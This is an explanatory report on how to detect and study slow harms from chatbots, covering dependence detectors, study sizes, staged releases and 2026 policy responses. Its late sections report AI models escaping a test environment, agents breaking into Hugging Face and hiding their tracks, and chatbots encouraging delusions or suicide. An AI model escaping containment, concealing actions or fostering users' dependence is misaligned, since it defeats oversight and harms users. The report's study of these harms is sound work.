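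Their argument rests on published research, and companies may monitor more than they disclose. OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users are a partial exception because they included emotional attachment, but they cannot show whether individual users are becoming more attached over time. California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also focuses on crises. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services. Starting with suicide is sensible because death is irreversible and a quick response can prevent it, but this leaves slower harms unmeasured.

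Williams and colleagues base their remedy on psychotherapy, where a supervisor regularly reviews a therapist's work with each patient. The equivalent for chatbots would be software that tracks conversations across many sessions, checks for growing dependence and passes worrying cases to someone who can act. Deciding which cases are worrying is difficult, because a person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be withdrawing from friends or practising Spanish.

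They also want developers to explain to regulators how a chatbot's values, training and monitoring make it likely to be safe, and to support this with evidence from real use. The evidence matters more than the explanation, because a product with a plausible explanation can still do harm. Australia's medical regulator has taken a firmer position. According to Williams and colleagues, it says that a general-purpose AI system may count as a medical device if it is used for a medical purpose. Developers must then either prevent that use or show that it is safe, which puts the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does.

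In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft tested detectors that look at what the AI does instead of whether the user has been harmed. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly cause psychological harm. For example, a chatbot might claim to have emotions, present itself as better than human friends, or promise to agree with the user whatever the evidence. They used AI to generate and label 47,062 responses, and one person checked a sample of the labels. In the best system, a filter that needs little compute picked out suspicious responses and a language model then classified them. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the responses that showed the behaviour.

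The detector could do much worse on ordinary conversations, where these behaviours are rarer. If a fifth of the test responses showed a given behaviour, a detector with those scores would wrongly flag about 3% of the harmless responses. At that rate, about four in five flags would be false if only 1 in 100 everyday responses showed the behaviour. The team therefore checked some flags on conversations outside its test set. It also found that flags tended to cluster within conversations, so a long run of flags is more informative than any single one.

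These detectors are most promising as a measure of exposure, because hours of use are a poor one. Researchers could count how often a chatbot encouraged each user's attachment, then compare how lonely those users were a year later, much as others compared PFOA exposure with disease. But a developer could ruin the measure by training its models to avoid being flagged, as Google's accidental penalty for mentioning shortcuts illustrates.

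Pooling data can also reveal faults that are too rare to notice in any one place. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses the same model for discharge summaries, appointment notes and patient instructions. Suppose each task normally produces 20 omissions a month, and the number rises to 26. Chance would produce 26 or more in a single task about one month in nine, so the rise would probably not cause concern. Across all three tasks, the total rises from 60 to 78, and chance would produce a total at least that high only about one month in 70.

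Kellogg and colleagues also recommend that clinicians regularly do important tasks without AI, to keep up their skills. If hospitals recorded the results, they could continuously track how well clinicians perform unaided. With these records, the Polish clinics in the colonoscopy study could have seen whether their doctors' detection rates recovered.

### How many users a study needs

Suppose a new feature raises the share of chatbot users who are dependent from 2.0% to 2.2%. Among 800 million users, that would be 1.6 million more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need

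*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.022 × 0.978) / (0.002)² ≈ 81,000

people in each group. They would expect about 1,620 dependent users in one group and 1,782 in the other.

A large AI company could easily run this study, since two groups of 81,000 make up only 0.02% of 800 million users. Outside researchers would struggle, because paying each participant $50 would alone cost about $8 million. The trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants. A trial of that size with two equal groups could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the rate reached about 5.4%.

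An imperfect questionnaire makes the task harder. If it identifies every dependent person but wrongly labels 3% of the others as dependent, the researchers need about 200,000 people in each group, because the false positives add to the background rate.

A harm concentrated in one group of users is much easier to find. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test AI as if every user were a typical adult, although children, teenagers and older people may be more vulnerable. If teenagers made up a tenth of users and accounted for the whole rise in dependence, their rate would double from 2% to 4%. A study could detect that with about 1,100 teenagers in each group, which is small enough for outside researchers to run. They would have to decide in advance to look at teenagers, though, because anyone who searches dozens of groups will find some apparent harm by chance.

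Even a large study needs a fair comparison, and people who use a new feature heavily differ from people who ignore it, so the company should choose at random who gets it. In a staged release, it might give the feature to 81,000 randomly chosen users for six months and compare them with 81,000 who do not have it. If the feature is harmful, about 160 more people become dependent before the company finds out, instead of 1.6 million with a full release. If it is useful, everyone else waits six months for it. Alternatively, the company could release it to everyone except a small comparison group. Only that group would have to wait, but everyone else would be exposed to any harm while the study ran.

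In either case, the comparison group must last as long as the harm takes to appear. In the 1970s, researchers studying lead had no children with low exposure to study, and AI researchers will have the same problem if every user gets each new feature within weeks. People in the comparison group may also switch to a competitor's chatbot that has the feature. A staged release also measures only the effects of the new feature, not the effects of chatbots in general. To measure those, researchers could pay regular users to stop for a month, as economists did with Facebook users in 2018, but this would reveal only effects that fade within a month.

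Companies have a reason not to run such studies, because opponents could use the results in court. Companies also disclose little about what happens after they release a model. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers averaged 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use, the lowest score for any area.

Giving outside researchers access to months of private conversations would help, but these are about as sensitive as medical records. An AI company could run the researchers' programs on its own computers and return only summary results, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel System. Akpinar and colleagues reduce the privacy risk by examining only the chatbot's responses, although these often repeat what the user has just confided.

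The legal settlement over PFOA may be the best model for keeping studies independent. A company could pay for the study, let independent researchers design it, and agree in advance to publish whatever they find. None of the three state laws requires anything like this. A regulator could start with the few companies that have hundreds of millions of users, since they can study small effects most cheaply and would do the most damage if they missed one.

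### Did visible events lead to action in 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, the White House reached an agreement with leading AI companies, and eight states sued OpenAI. Both actions followed widely reported events, which is consistent with the idea that governments respond to visible harm, although the full sequence fits that idea less neatly.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
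| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 30 July to September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclose break-ins by their models |
| Mid-September 2026 | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI warn of serious danger |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies sign the White House accord |
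| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines under the accord |

The break-ins happened while companies were testing their models' hacking abilities. In the most dramatic case, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, and about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to cover their tracks. ABC7 Chicago's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that later, after a safety researcher resigned publicly, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of serious risks within days of each other, and Elon Musk repeated a warning he first gave in 2014. This fits Caviola and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to warn when others have already done so.

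About two weeks later, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide, and more than a dozen other private lawsuits followed, alleging various harms. Florida sued in June 2026 and the eight other states in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users.

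The break-ins came before the accord and could have influenced it, but the timing alone does not show that they did. AI was becoming more capable throughout 2026, which could have caused both the break-ins and the government's concern. The companies may also have wanted a voluntary agreement to prevent stricter laws, and officials may have been preparing one before the summer. Records of the negotiations would be much better evidence than the dates.

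The three state laws are evidence that governments can act on a forecast, before a visible disaster. All three governors signed before the first of these disclosures, and the laws deal mainly with catastrophes that had not happened. But those catastrophes were sudden events, which are easier to imagine and describe in a law than a slow decline in skill or friendship.

The break-ins also show how narrow the new definitions are. ABC7 Chicago's account mentions no injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases, so California law probably did not require Anthropic to report them. OpenAI might have had to report its case because its agents tried to hide what they were doing, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of some of the year's most widely discussed AI incidents even though the law may not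 have required anyone to report them.

The lawsuits are partly about slow harm, because delusions can build up over months of conversation. But the lawsuits became possible only once particular people had died or fallen ill and their families could point to the conversations. No state has sued over pupils learning less maths with an ordinary chatbot. This does not prove that governments are neglecting the loss of learning, since nobody yet knows whether it lasts, and weaker evidence justifies a weaker response. For now, it would be reasonable to pay for longer studies that could settle the question.

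The states' lawsuits may produce some of that evidence. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public generally does not have to prove what made each user ill, which is the hardest problem in cases about statistical victims. It can also demand internal documents. If OpenAI has tracked its users' attachment or loneliness over months, the courts may be the first outsiders to see the results, as they were with DuPont's files on PFOA.
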